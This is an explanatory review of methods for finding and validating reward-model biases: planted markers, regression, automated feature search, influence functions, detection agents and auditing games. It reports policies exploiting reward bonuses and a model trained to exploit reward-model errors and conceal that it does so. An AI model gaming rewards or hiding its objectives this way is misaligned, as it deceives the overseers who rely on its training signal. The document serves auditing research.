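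In a second experiment, the researchers did bias the labels. A language model recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men, and only the person's name and pronouns varied. If the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype, the researchers flipped the label with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Between 52 and 58 per cent of the original preferences matched the stereotype, rising to 100 per cent when the flip probability was 1. The researchers trained five ordinary neural reward models on 400 such pairs and refitted the regression with 200 of them. They then fine-tuned language models on the responses that each reward model preferred. As more labels were flipped, stereotyped recommendations increased substantially with the neural reward models but changed little with the regression.

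The regression did not pass on the bias, which is a success for Gaebler and colleagues but would be a failure for a diagnostic, because the weights could hardly express a strong preference planted in the labels. One feature measured whether a response treated people differently by gender, but none recorded which gender it favoured. The bias is also an interaction between gender and job. It favours one job for women and the other for men, so neither job has an advantage on average. To find it, a regression would need a feature for whether the job matches the stereotype for the name.

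However, the comparison with the neural models is not quite even. The regression had half as many biased pairs and was also fitted to unchanged rankings from three other tasks, with up to nine candidates each. By my count, the biased pairs supplied about 200 of the 3,200 choices in all the rankings, or 6 per cent.

 The smaller dose may explain part of the regression's stability.

The paper does not report a direct recovery test, which would regress the neural reward models' scores on the stereotype feature and check whether the coefficient rose with the share of flipped labels. The results could be compared with the coefficients expected from Bradley–Terry training. If 55 per cent of the original preferences match the stereotype, the expected log-odds coefficient is 0.20 with no flipping, 0.99 at a flip probability of 0.4 and 2.31 at 0.8.

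Wu's random label swaps did not favour any marker, so there was no planted effect for a regression to recover. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39, but this does not show that each extra word added more points, because a correlation also depends on how widely the scores vary. The same rise would occur if each word added as many points as before and the spread of scores fell to 41 per cent of its original value.

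A useful test also has to be hard enough that regression could fail. Adding a bonus to an existing model's scores is too easy if the experimenter subtracts the control's coefficient, because the difference always equals the bonus. Inserting the marker into randomly chosen test responses is also too easy, because marked and unmarked responses then have the same average quality, so there is no omitted-variable bias. The experimenter should train the bias into the model, run the regression on responses in which the marker naturally appears more often in better or worse answers, and compare the coefficient with the effect of inserting the marker programmatically.

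## Can automated discovery find a bias that nobody named?

Unlike rewriting and regression, automated discovery has to come up with the feature itself. There is limited evidence that it can do this for planted biases. Wang and colleagues appear to have published the only recall test on a reward model. They tested only the first step of their search, and they added the bias to the scores rather than having a model learn it.

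### How the search works

Wang and colleagues search one topic at a time, because a reward model may favour a feature in one kind of conversation and not in another. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write the prompts for each. The search then goes as follows:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
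2. For each prompt, a language model reads several answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences. The team reverse the scores and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, so that the model looks for faults. They don't mention reward model biases, because the model might then list the ones it has read about. After similar proposals are merged, 64 candidates remain.
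3. GPT-5-mini rewrites sampled answers to add each candidate feature. The average change in score measures the reward model's preference. The judge compares the same pairs, and its win rate is the share in which it prefers the version with the feature.
4. The search drops candidates that lower the score, up to 40 per cent of the total, and candidates that the judge prefers, up to 30 per cent. From the rest it keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
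5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search repeats steps 3 and 4 with the survivors and their variations. Four such rounds add 256 candidates to the original 64, and the last round keeps ten.
6. Three rewriting models test these ten on new prompts. A candidate passes if the reward model favours it, the judge disfavours it and both results are statistically significant. Finally, the team remove duplicates and anything that people would not mind.

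A topic typically ends with between zero and five candidates.

### The recall test

Wang and colleagues planted biases towards three markers that a text-matching pattern can detect: an affirmative opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used one ordinary reward model in both roles. If $r$ is its score and $m$ is 1 for a marked response and 0 otherwise, the two scorers are

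$$r_1 = r + b\,m + e_1, \qquad r_2 = r - b\,m + e_2$$

The first stands in for the reward model and gains a preference for the marker, while the second stands in for the judge and gains an aversion to it. The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are Gaussian noise of adjustable size $a$, which represents all the other features that affect a score. For each setting, the team ran the hypothesis step (step 2) ten times and counted how often it proposed the right marker.

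The first experiment planted only the affirmative opening, kept the bonus fixed and varied the noise. The hypothesis step could still propose relevant features when the bonus was very small compared with the noise.

That may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a language model reads two marked and two unmarked responses of equal quality, and the bonus is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The marked pair then has the higher average score only 58 per cent of the time, so the scores are weak evidence about the marker. A model that still names it must be relying mostly on something else. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the step does not strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones.

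All three markers are also well-known reward model biases, so a language model might guess them without looking at the scores. Running the same test with a bonus of zero would show how often this happens. If the model proposed "starts with Sure" in six of ten runs without a bonus and in eight of ten with a large one, the bonus would account for only two of the eight. An arbitrary marker, such as a second sentence that begins with a preposition, would be harder to guess.

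### Why the presence rate matters

The second experiment varied the presence rate, the share of sampled responses that contain the marker. Success was highest at intermediate rates and fell when nearly all or almost none of the responses had the marker. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, partly because each point comes from ten runs. The team varied the rate by choosing different combinations of marker and topic, so the topics may explain some of the differences.

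Part of the pattern follows from the sampling. The language model can connect a marker with the score only if it sees some responses with the marker and some without. If the presence rate is $p$ and it reads $n$ independent responses to a prompt, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Wang and colleagues show the model "several" responses per prompt. The table gives the chance for four, eight and sixteen.

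| Presence rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |

An average presence rate can overstate how often responses to the same prompt differ. Suppose half of the prompts produce a list 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, but the chance that four responses to a prompt include some with a list and some without is only 19 per cent. It would be 88 per cent if every prompt produced a list half the time.

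However, the search uses many prompts, so a complete lack of contrast is unlikely. With a presence rate of 5 per cent, four responses per prompt and 16 prompts, the chance that at least one prompt has both marked and unmarked responses is 96 per cent. A rare marker must therefore have other disadvantages. When a prompt has both kinds at this rate, usually only one of the four responses is marked. That response also differs from the other three in length, tone and content, and the model can propose only a fixed number of features. Because the model considers each prompt separately, it can't detect that the marked response scores well every time.

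The drop at high presence rates suggests that the hypothesis step responds to differences between responses rather than just listing conspicuous features, since a marker is most conspicuous when every response has it. It is less clear whether the step also responds to differences in their scores, because a model that proposed whatever varied, regardless of the scores, could produce both of the published results. The search could still work in that case, since later steps measure the effect on the score, but finding a bias would depend heavily on how many candidates the search can test.

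### Reaching a feature through mutation

Mutation may allow the search to find a feature that the sampled responses lack. In their search on political opinions, Wang and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. They traced the candidate back to a single response with a typing error:

| Round | Candidate | Effect on score | Judge's win rate |
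|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has small spelling mistakes or typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeats some words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Leaves wider gaps than usual between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Puts three spaces after each word | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two candidates in this line, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have dropped the line before reaching the feature that the model rewarded. The line survived because the filter removes at most 40 per cent of candidates for lowering the score, and because selection also favours features with low win rates from the judge. A candidate with a win rate of 0.00 leaves the Pareto frontier only if another candidate has the same win rate and a better effect on the score.

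Triple spacing is also easy to verify, because a program can insert the spaces. Wang and colleagues tested the feature on other topics and found the preference in most, but not all, of those where users wanted conversational plain text.

The finding depended on one typo in one response, and nobody knows how often mutation would reach a given target. Wang and colleagues compared three searches with 320 candidates each. One made four variations per survivor over several rounds, another made eight over fewer rounds, and the third tested all 320 at once. The search with the most rounds looked best and the single-round search worst, but the team ran each search once, and only six topics produced any results. Planting a bias would test this more directly. An experimenter could add a bonus for triple spaces, remove every sampled response that contains them, and count how often the full search finds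 the feature.

### What the recall test leaves out

The recall test measures only the recall of the hypothesis step, though Wang and colleagues describe it in the abstract of their conference paper as validating their pipeline's recall. Later steps can also lose a real bias. In the earlier example, a bias with an effect of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.40 passed validation 47 per cent of the time when there were ten candidates. If the hypothesis step proposed that bias in 80 per cent of runs, the complete search would report it in at most 38 per cent.

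The judge can also prevent the pipeline from finding a planted bias. If an experimenter plants a preference for a harmless marker that doesn't affect the judge's choices, the marker's win rate will be about 0.5 and it will fail the final test, however much it raises the reward model's score. The recall test avoids this problem by subtracting the bonus from the second scorer. In a test of the whole pipeline, the experimenter could replace the judge with a control model and look for features that raise the planted model's score by more than the control's. Wang and colleagues say their set-up works for any two models, as long as one favours the feature and the other disfavours it. A control model might do neither, so the pass rule would have to compare the feature's effects on the two models' scores.

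The planted bias was also a fixed bonus for matching a pattern. A learned preference might be broader, which could make it easier to find, or limited to some kinds of prompt, which would make it harder to find.

Planting the preference in the labels brings a test closer to this situation. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues used a language model to compress a set of preference labels into a short list of principles. They tested the method on synthetic data whose labels followed rules they had chosen, and measured how well a language model could reproduce the labels from the list. The correct answer was known, but the test didn't include a reward model, which might have learned the rules imperfectly. As with regression, a wrong rule can also predict the labels accurately. If the well-organised answers are exactly the ones with lists, the principle "prefer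 organised answers" will perfectly reproduce labels that favour lists.

### How many discoveries are false?

Wang and colleagues have not measured a false-positive rate, but their filters make chance an unlikely explanation for most of their findings. The correction for multiple tests limits the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent per topic, so a reward model with no biases would be expected to produce a candidate in only about one topic in 20. Wang and colleagues found candidates in seven topics.

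The team then tested the 17 candidates from these topics more strictly, on unseen prompts. They took the median of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it, and multiplied by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. A candidate passed if the result was below 0.01, which required a median p-value below about 0.0003. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. Some of the other seven may be real biases that were too weak for such a strict threshold, or the judge's preference against them may have been too small.

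But statistical significance doesn't show that the description is right. Wang and colleagues print 15 pairs of original and rewritten responses, covering five randomly chosen candidates out of the 17. Eight of the originals are brief refusals or statements that the model can't verify something. As in the earlier concert example, a higher score might come from adding any sentence, not from the feature itself. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would distinguish the two explanations. The judge's disapproval is also weak support for the description, because unrequested additions often make an answer worse.

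A description can also be true but too narrow. On prompts about made-up events, the search reported a preference for brief quotations attributed to a named official. The team suspected a broader preference, for specific false details that are not obviously wrong, and wrote that description themselves. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 16 per cent of pairs. If an experimenter had planted the broader preference, a strict matching rule might have counted the search's report as a miss.

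### Recovery and verification in UNMASK

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline for text classifiers, finds correlations in the data and separately tests whether a model uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each pattern it proposes as a short program. On MNLI, it proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172, and statistical tests and a ranking reduced these to the final ten.

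Nobody planted the biases in MNLI, but earlier research had established which ones BERT and RoBERTa rely on, which is why Ravuru and Srivastava chose these models. UNMASK recovered the two best-known types, word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. Both may appear in a language model's training data, so recovering them is weaker evidence than recovering an arbitrary planted marker.

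CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, gives something closer to a recovery rate. Annotators had marked mentions of eight demographic groups, but UNMASK did not use these annotations. The ten patterns it selected covered six of the eight groups and missed "male" and "female". A simpler method, which picked the ten words most strongly associated with a label, found only insults and covered none of the groups. The annotations aren't a complete list of the classifier's biases, so this result measures only how well UNMASK recovers one known kind of bias.

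In the verification stage, a language model edits the pattern out while trying to preserve the correct label, and UNMASK checks whether the prediction changes. All ten CivilComments patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. But when a comment contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, which can make each look more important than it is. When the editor removed patterns one at a time, the interjection pattern no longer passed for BERT.

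The most useful evidence on false positives comes from sentiment classification. UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, all of them lists of words such as "awful" or "superb". It could test 13 of the 20, and none passed. Removing the listed words while keeping the sentiment lowered the predicted probability of the associated label by less than one percentage point on average. This is encouraging but imprecise, because even if these were 13 independent null features, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 21 per cent. The result also comes from one model and one training run.

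Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. By the same reasoning, insults are part of what a toxicity classifier should detect. Yet a pattern for words such as "idiot" and "stupid" passed verification on CivilComments with the largest effect of all, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 percentage points. The test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but someone still has to judge whether the classifier should use it.

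A failed verification doesn't prove that a model ignores the feature either. One MNLI pattern looks for a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. It had the strongest association with contradiction, at an odds ratio of 10.01, but failed verification for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. However, the pattern's reported average effect is 7.4 percentage points, which is larger than the effects of two patterns that passed for BERT. It occurs in only 1 per cent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

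Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery stages to RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark with chosen and rejected responses in six subsets. This experiment used no reward model, so the results describe the benchmark's labels. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals were associated with the chosen response, with an odds ratio of 161. This may only reflect that refusing was the right answer. In the Focus subset, length and formatting were mostly associated with rejected responses, the opposite of the usual reward model bias.

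In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived. The labels may be unrelated to surface features, or they may be related in a way that UNMASK's short programs can't express. Ravuru and Srivastava say that discovery alone can't distinguish between these explanations. There may also have been too little data. One way to test this would be to plant a simple marker in this subset that favours the chosen response as strongly as in the other subsets, then run the search again. If UNMASK found the marker, lack of data would be a less likely explanation.

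### Does repairing the model confirm the discovery?

He and colleagues check their discoveries by using them to improve the reward model. They applied RewardExplainer to 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, kept explanations that passed their two-way rewriting test, and grouped them into six candidate biases:

- padding an answer with extra words
- using polished, prestigious language
- repeating details that the user provided
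- adding related uses that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the content justifies
- quoting precise uncertainty ranges to seem credible

These may have been easier for the search to find because its training data included pairs from earlier research on known reward model biases, including the study *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

To repair a reward model, the team took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add one of the candidate biases to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They removed pairs in which the rewrite had failed or the chosen response was no longer clearly better, and trained the reward model further on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of general preference data. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the original model, the copy trained on general data and the repaired copy, in that order.

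| Reward model | RewardHackBench (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The first two benchmarks test resistance to misleading features, and the third tests general ability. The repair beat general data on both bias benchmarks for all three models, though by less than half a point for Skywork. General data alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of the improvement on RewardHackBench, so comparing scores only before and after the repair would have overstated how much the discoveries helped.

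The remaining improvement may not come from the six named biases either. In RewardHackBench's "style" category, the repaired models did no better than those trained on general data, although several of the candidate biases concern style. The repair data also had an irrelevant feature added only to rejected responses, and training on such pairs might teach a reward model to penalize embellishment of any kind. A better comparison would use pairs made in the same way with features that the search had not reported. If this placebo repair worked equally well, there would be little reason to credit the improvement to the discovered biases.

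A repair test has an advantage over planting because it works on ordinary reward models with the biases they learned in training, and it doesn't require a complete list of those biases. It also measures whether a discovery leads to a better model, which is what developers ultimately want to know. But it can't give a recovery rate, because it doesn't reveal which biases the search missed. It also can't give a false-positive rate if the repair treats six candidates together, since two real biases could produce all of the improvement. Repairing one candidate at a time would help, but a false description can still improve the model if it overlaps with a real bias. For example, penalising "padding" might reduce a preference for lists if the padded responses contain more lists.

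An experimenter could combine the two tests by planting a bias, running the search and using its results to repair the model. Measuring the marker's effect before and after the repair, by inserting it with a script, would show how much of the planted preference remained. Suppose the marker is "Sure", its effect is 1.5 points and the search returns the description "sounds eager". If a repair based on that description reduces the effect to 0.3 and a placebo repair reduces it only to 1.2, the description was useful even though it did not include the exact word.

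## Can the bias be traced in the training labels or in a policy trained on the reward?

A bias planted through training also leaves evidence outside the reward model. It begins in the preference labels and may later appear in the policy, the language model that developers train to raise the score. Investigators can find corrupted labels moderately well if they already suspect a particular bias. A policy's behaviour can reveal that something is wrong with the reward, but it may also show no sign of a large bias or include habits that never raised the score.

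### How influence functions score a label

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Suppose the weight of pair $d_i$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The model's parameters then shift by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(d_i)$, where $\nabla\ell(d_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on that pair and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves. To judge whether the shift is harmful, the investigator needs a small validation set of pairs with trusted labels. If $L$ is the loss on that set, the influence of the pair is

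$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

A positive value means extra weight on the pair would raise the validation loss. Min and colleagues flag a pair as biased if its influence exceeds a chosen threshold. Their reward models have 42 million trainable parameters, which makes $H$ far too large to invert, so they approximate the formula with dot products of compressed gradients.

A model with one parameter shows what the influence responds to. Suppose a reward model scores responses by length alone, at $\beta$ points per word, and the winner of a training pair is $\delta$ words longer than the loser ($\delta$ is negative if the winner is shorter). If the shorter response won every validation pair, the validation loss rises with $\beta$ at some slope $g > 0$, and

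$$I = \frac{g\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\delta)\big)\,\delta}{H}$$

The influence has the same sign as $\delta$, so it is positive for every pair that the longer response won, whether somebody flipped the label or the longer response was better. If the longer response won every validation pair instead, $g$ would be negative and all the signs would reverse.

### Searching for flipped labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public helpfulness data. For the length bias, they made the longer response the winner in a fifth of their 15,000 pairs, which changed 6.56 per cent of all labels. For sycophancy, two language models rated how much each response flattered or agreed with the user, from 1 to 5. The team flipped the label wherever the winner was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17 per cent of labels. They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on each altered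 dataset. The validation sets contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was shorter and 171 in which it was less sycophantic.

They compared influence with four other ways of scoring a pair. Two use the reward model's predictions. One is the probability the model gives to the labelled winner, and the other is the entropy of its prediction, which is highest when both responses get equal probability. The other two measure how far the model's internal activations on the pair are from those on the validation pairs. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5.

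| Method | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | False alarms at 80% recovery, length | False alarms at 80% recovery, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 70% | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% | 76% |

Influence clearly did best, though its lead was smaller over GPT-4o, which judged which response was more helpful. At the same false-positive rate, influence detected 5.3 per cent more of the length flips and 14.8 per cent more of the sycophancy flips. Using GPT-4o requires neither the reward model nor its gradients, so it is a serious alternative for detecting length flips.

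A cruder rule flags every pair that the longer response won. Making the longer response win a fifth of the pairs changed only 6.56 per cent of the labels, so the longer response must already have won about two-thirds of those pairs. If the rest of the data is similar, about 72 per cent of the unflipped labels also favour the longer response. The crude rule then catches every flipped label, with a false-positive rate of 72 per cent and an AUC of 0.64, which is better than all four of the simpler methods. This rule cannot separate flipped pairs from unflipped pairs that the longer response won, but influence must rank the flipped pair higher at least 72 per cent of the time to reach its AUC of 0.800.

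### How many flagged labels are corrupt?

An AUC of 0.8 sounds good, but it doesn't depend on how rare the flipped labels are. If a share $\pi$ of labels is corrupt, and a detector catches a share $R$ of them with a false-positive rate of $F$, the share of flagged labels that are really corrupt is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Of the 15,000 pairs in the length experiment, 984 had flipped labels. A detector that caught 80 per cent of them with a 10 per cent false-positive rate would flag 787 flipped labels and 1,402 others, so only 36 per cent of the labels it flagged would be flipped. The measured false-positive rate at 80 per cent recovery was 34 per cent, which lowers that share to 14 per cent. For sycophancy, the share was 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if labels were picked at random.

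Some of the false alarms may be real errors by the original annotators. To check this, Min and colleagues ran the method on the original, unflipped labels and had four people judge the responses without seeing the labels. With the length validation set, the judges disagreed with 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. With the sycophancy set, they disagreed with 55 and 33, respectively. But the judges agreed with 38 of the 100 most suspicious labels in the length test, so high influence is a reason to check a label but isn't enough to justify reversing it automatically.

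### The investigator has to choose the bias

The results depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used pairs that the longer response had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, almost exactly the original result, as expected from the one-parameter model. Influence functions can identify which labels push a model towards length, but the investigator has to decide whether that push is a bias. An investigator who doesn't suspect the marker has no obvious way to choose a validation set that would reveal it.

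About 50 validation pairs were enough, but they have to resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.620 with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and responses are quite different from those in the training data.

A suspicious label also doesn't show that the reward model learned the bias. The team's retraining experiment gives some evidence on whether it did. They reversed as many labels as they had originally flipped, choosing those with the highest influence, and trained a new model. The table combines their two length validation sets, weighted by size.

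| Training labels | Chooses the shorter response | Agrees with the validation label |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| After reversing the most suspicious 6.56% | 59.3% | 48.8% |
| Original labels | 58.3% | 49.0% |

The planted labels moved the model's choices towards longer responses by about five points, and the reversal more than undid this. Yet most of the reversed labels had probably never been flipped, because the method's average precision was only 0.237. An investigator can apparently remove a length preference by reversing any labels that favour length, so a successful repair doesn't show that the corrupt labels were found. All three models also agreed with the validation labels no more often than chance, so the result may not hold for a reward model that judges quality well. The sycophancy models did better, at 64 to 70 per cent.

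Influence is most useful for diagnosing a reward model after another method has found a bias. It can then help show whether the preference labels encourage that bias. If they don't, the bias may have come from the base model, and influence computed on the preference data can't trace it there.

### When a policy exploits a known bonus

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whatever raises its score, so a trained policy might expose a bias that nobody thought to test. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting known biases in rubric-based training, where a language model judge scores each response against written criteria. They planted four types of bias: specific words, a tone marked by phrases such as blessings, self-praise, and a fixed format. Whenever a second judge detected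 the planted feature, the team added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the first judge's score, and they trained the policy on the total. They call the score without the bonus unbiased, although the first judge may have biases of its own. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B with each bias on two data sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

The team used two measurements to date the start of exploitation. The first is the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores, which is 0.5 times the share of responses that receive the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the marker according to fixed text patterns. The onset is the first training step at which both measurements, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. The team tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30 per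 cent, and took the most common onset step. The second measurement alone would be misleading because marked responses will be over-represented among the top-scoring ones. A response needs a score of at least 0.99 to count as top-scoring, but one that receives the bonus needs an unbiased score of only 0.49.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not learn the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, although the bonus was as large as in the other settings.

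| Bias and data set | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate | Agent's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | padding with commentary on the answer |
| Words, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | greater length, citing "feel free" |
| Words, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | verbosity and repeated "empower" |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | format template |
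| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | self-praise |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | commentary on the answer |

The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses contained the marker during the first 60 steps. A value near 1 means the marker was about equally common in both. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful responses. A plausible reason is that learning to do the task well initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and it did not hold when the team repeated two settings (format on VerInstruct and words on HealthBench) with a smaller and a larger bonus. At both bonus sizes, the policy took longer to exploit the bias with the higher odds ratio.

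The same bonus of 0.5 therefore led to exploitation at step 68, at step 478 or not at all. How soon a policy adopts a marker is a poor guide to how strongly the reward favours it. The absence of the marker from a policy's responses is also weak evidence that the reward model has no bias, because the policy may hardly ever have produced the marker and so never have received the bonus. Inserting the marker into ordinary responses and scoring them with the reward model would reveal the bias whether or not the policy had adopted the marker.

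### Reading the training logs

The last two columns of the table come from a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. The estimates from the better of its two versions were off by 20 steps on average, and four of the six fell within the reference range. Estimates from Claude Code, a general coding agent, were off by 33 steps on average with the same underlying model. A simpler monitor, which judged sampled steps one at a time, raised no alert in three of the six runs.

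The agent described the biases less reliably than it dated them. It described self-praise and format well, but it reported the tone bias as padding and listed length first for one of the word biases. The agent's other version dated the self-praise bias on HealthBench to step 459, one step early, but called it a format template. An investigator relying on that description would have tested the judge for a preference for templates instead of self-praise.

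Both may be reasonable descriptions of how the responses changed. A policy can learn several habits at once, and not all of them raise the score. The log shows that a habit became more common as scores rose, which is the same kind of evidence as an unadjusted comparison of marked and unmarked responses. Counterfactual pairs are still needed to find out which habit raises the score.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs with exploitation, so its false-positive rate is unknown. The two settings where the policy ignored the bonus and the runs trained without a bonus would have been natural controls. Some of the agent's tools check for known types of reward exploitation, which may have made these biases easier to find than an arbitrary marker would be.

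### An auditing game with 52 invented errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test in which investigators had to explain a policy's odd behaviour. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, partly with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those errors, and to conceal that it was doing so.

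The resulting model also exploited the five errors left out of this second stage. It had learned a general tendency to behave in ways that, according to its training text, reward models score highly. Treating all 52 habits as biases of the simulated reward model would therefore have been wrong for five of them.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The researchers planned to ask each team why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, a habit that was one of the five errors never rewarded in training. To succeed, a team had to attribute this habit to the model's beliefs about reward model errors and identify more than 90 per cent of the 52 errors.

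| Team | Access | How they found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model weights and training data | inspecting internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | model weights and training data | writing the start of the model's answers, then inspecting internal features | 31 |
| 3 | the same, but no internal features | writing the start of its answers, then keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | conversation with the model only | did not find them | more than 70 |

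The three teams with training data succeeded, while the fourth identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. Access to the data was probably decisive, because some of the documents in it contained the answer. These documents made up only 0.01 per cent of the 4.5 million text sequences in one of the data sets, but once a team had found one, listing the other errors was easy. A search with an ordinary text-similarity model could also have found them without any access to the audited model. Searching for the phrase that Team 1 used returned one of the documents as the 20th result.

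Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with data. A preference data set doesn't contain a document listing its biases, so the investigator has to infer them from thousands of labels, each of which may have a legitimate explanation. The game is therefore good evidence that people can find such a document in a large data set, but weak evidence that they could recover a bias spread across preference labels.

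Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of responses in which one exploited more of the errors than the other, and like the original, it also exploited errors left out of this training. Having the original model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed relevant information about reward models in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4 per cent. After the replication was trained in concealment, both methods revealed such information in almost no samples.

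An internal feature of the replicated model was active both when the model exploited several of the errors and when it read the documents describing them. This could suggest that several odd habits have a common cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the team ran no blind game, so nobody knows whether an investigator would have seen that it mattered. An investigator also couldn't use the feature to tell whether the reward model used in training had the errors, because habits that training never rewarded would look much the same.

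### Good tools don't guarantee a good investigation

In the auditing game, people decided which leads to follow. AuditBench, the collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, uses an automated investigator instead and compares 13 sets of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only converse with the model. Three additional ways of prompting the model left the rate almost unchanged, at 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. When a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the same three methods and returned all the results, the rate rose to 51.6 to 58.0 per cent. The methods could therefore produce useful evidence, but the investigator had not used them well on its own.

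Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the investigator by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. They found that tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the full investigation, and they give three reasons. Investigators often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. They had trouble separating relevant output from noise. Even when they saw the hidden behaviour, they did not always recognise it as the answer.

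A tool can also make the investigation worse. Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent and sometimes produced signs of misbehaviour that wasn't there. Another tool gave the investigator transcripts of conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. With these, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified an animal welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60.

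Most of these tools wouldn't work on a reward model, which returns a score and can't hold a conversation. But a tool could still work well while the investigator using it performs poorly. Suppose the planted marker is a header, and an automated investigator can request rewrites and scores. The rewrites may measure the effect of headers perfectly, but the investigator will miss the bias if it uses all its requests to test tone. To test the complete investigation, researchers would let the investigator choose its own experiments, then count how often its final report names the marker, both for the model with the planted bias and for a control.

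## Do planted biases resemble those that arise unplanned?

Planted biases are fairly similar to the simplest natural ones, such as a preference for bold type. They are much less similar to preferences for agreeing with the user or for invented details, which appear only on some prompts and are hard to separate from real quality. The table compares natural biases that researchers have measured with a typical planted bias, which is a bonus or a set of changed labels that favours one marker.

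| Property | Typical planted bias | Measured natural biases |
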